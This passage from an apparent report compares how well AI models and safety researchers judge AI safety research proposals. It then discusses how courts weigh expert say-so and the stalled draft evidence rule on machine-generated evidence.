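The recorded discussions suggest why people disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work. More often, the researchers had different expectations (23%), for example about whether a technique would generalise, or weighed importance, novelty and ease differently (21%). A careful reader could correct the misreadings, but the last two kinds of disagreement are over judgements that a layperson would want an expert to make. Haste may explain some of the rest, since a reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal,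 including the discussion.

To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the best would have had roughly a 40% chance of doing that well. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real ability. Still, no model came close to the researchers' 77%, even though AI systems were proving major theorems around the same time. Their success where a computer can check the answer is therefore a poor guide to their judgement here.

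Some models also failed the consistency test. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models whose probabilities changed more tended to score worse. A layperson could have found this inconsistency without knowing anything about safety research.

The 77% measures agreement, not how often the researchers are right. They chose this measure because, as they acknowledge on Anthropic's blog, human disagreement makes the right answer unclear. A model with better judgement than the experts would therefore lose marks where it disagreed with them. The ten researchers also came from a safety fellowship and a safety research centre, so they had presumably all accepted the early stages of the case for the field. Conceptual arguments are likely to be even harder to mark. An experiment may eventually show whether an empirical proposal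 was worth funding, but it may be impossible to test an argument about future systems until those systems exist.

### What courts do with an expert's say-so

Judges and jurors have to reach a verdict, so they can't leave such questions open. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he worked on. His experts cited four studies of groups of people, and experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses. The trial judge excluded their opinion, and the US Supreme Court upheld the decision. It held that a judge may find too great a gap between the data and an expert's opinion, and need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, or say-so.

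In this report's terms, the judge could check the data but not the step from the data to the conclusion. The knee argument has a similar gap, since the trial's figures apply to this patient only if the AI is right that the patient is like those in the trial. Under *Joiner*, a judge could exclude the testimony of an expert who offered no support for that claim.

A judge can apply this rule most confidently when a layperson could see the gap. For example, one of the four studies in *Joiner* didn't mention PCBs, which anyone can confirm by reading it. The rule is harder to apply when experts say that several weak studies add up. Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, objected that the trial judge had examined the studies one by one, while the experts had relied on all of them together. If the studies together supported the experts' conclusion, showing that no single study was enough didn't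 refute it. But a judge without scientific training can't easily tell whether weak studies add up or share the same flaw.

Scott Brewer (1998) argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* that when two well-qualified scientists disagree, lay judges and jurors can't choose between them for good reasons, even by considering their credentials and manner. The verdict may be right, but the losing side has lost for what amounts to an arbitrary reason. Brewer thought that whoever decides should have scientific training as well as legal authority. Justice Breyer suggested more modestly in *Joiner* that judges could appoint independent experts to help them. The judge would still face Goldman's problem in choosing the expert, though neither side would be paying that expert.

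The rule in *Joiner* is about human experts. A machine's conclusion can reach a court without one, for instance when a witness who has no idea how a facial-recognition system works runs it and reports a match. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) fears that any unreliability would be hidden in the program, where the other side couldn't expose it through cross-examination. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to hold such evidence to the standards for expert testimony. The side offering the evidence would have to show that it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

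Commenters on the draft disagreed about whether a human expert should always have to vouch for the AI. Some thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee's revised version ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets the judge rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. That order of preference seems sensible, although a validation test needs questions with known answers. An expert isn't a complete safeguard either. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help write his report.

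Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules declined to recommend the rule in May 2026, and that the committee above it sent the rule back for more study in June. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already said in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

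The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would rather use the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside court, but the advisory committee thinks that rule probably doesn't apply to a machine. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin warns that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.
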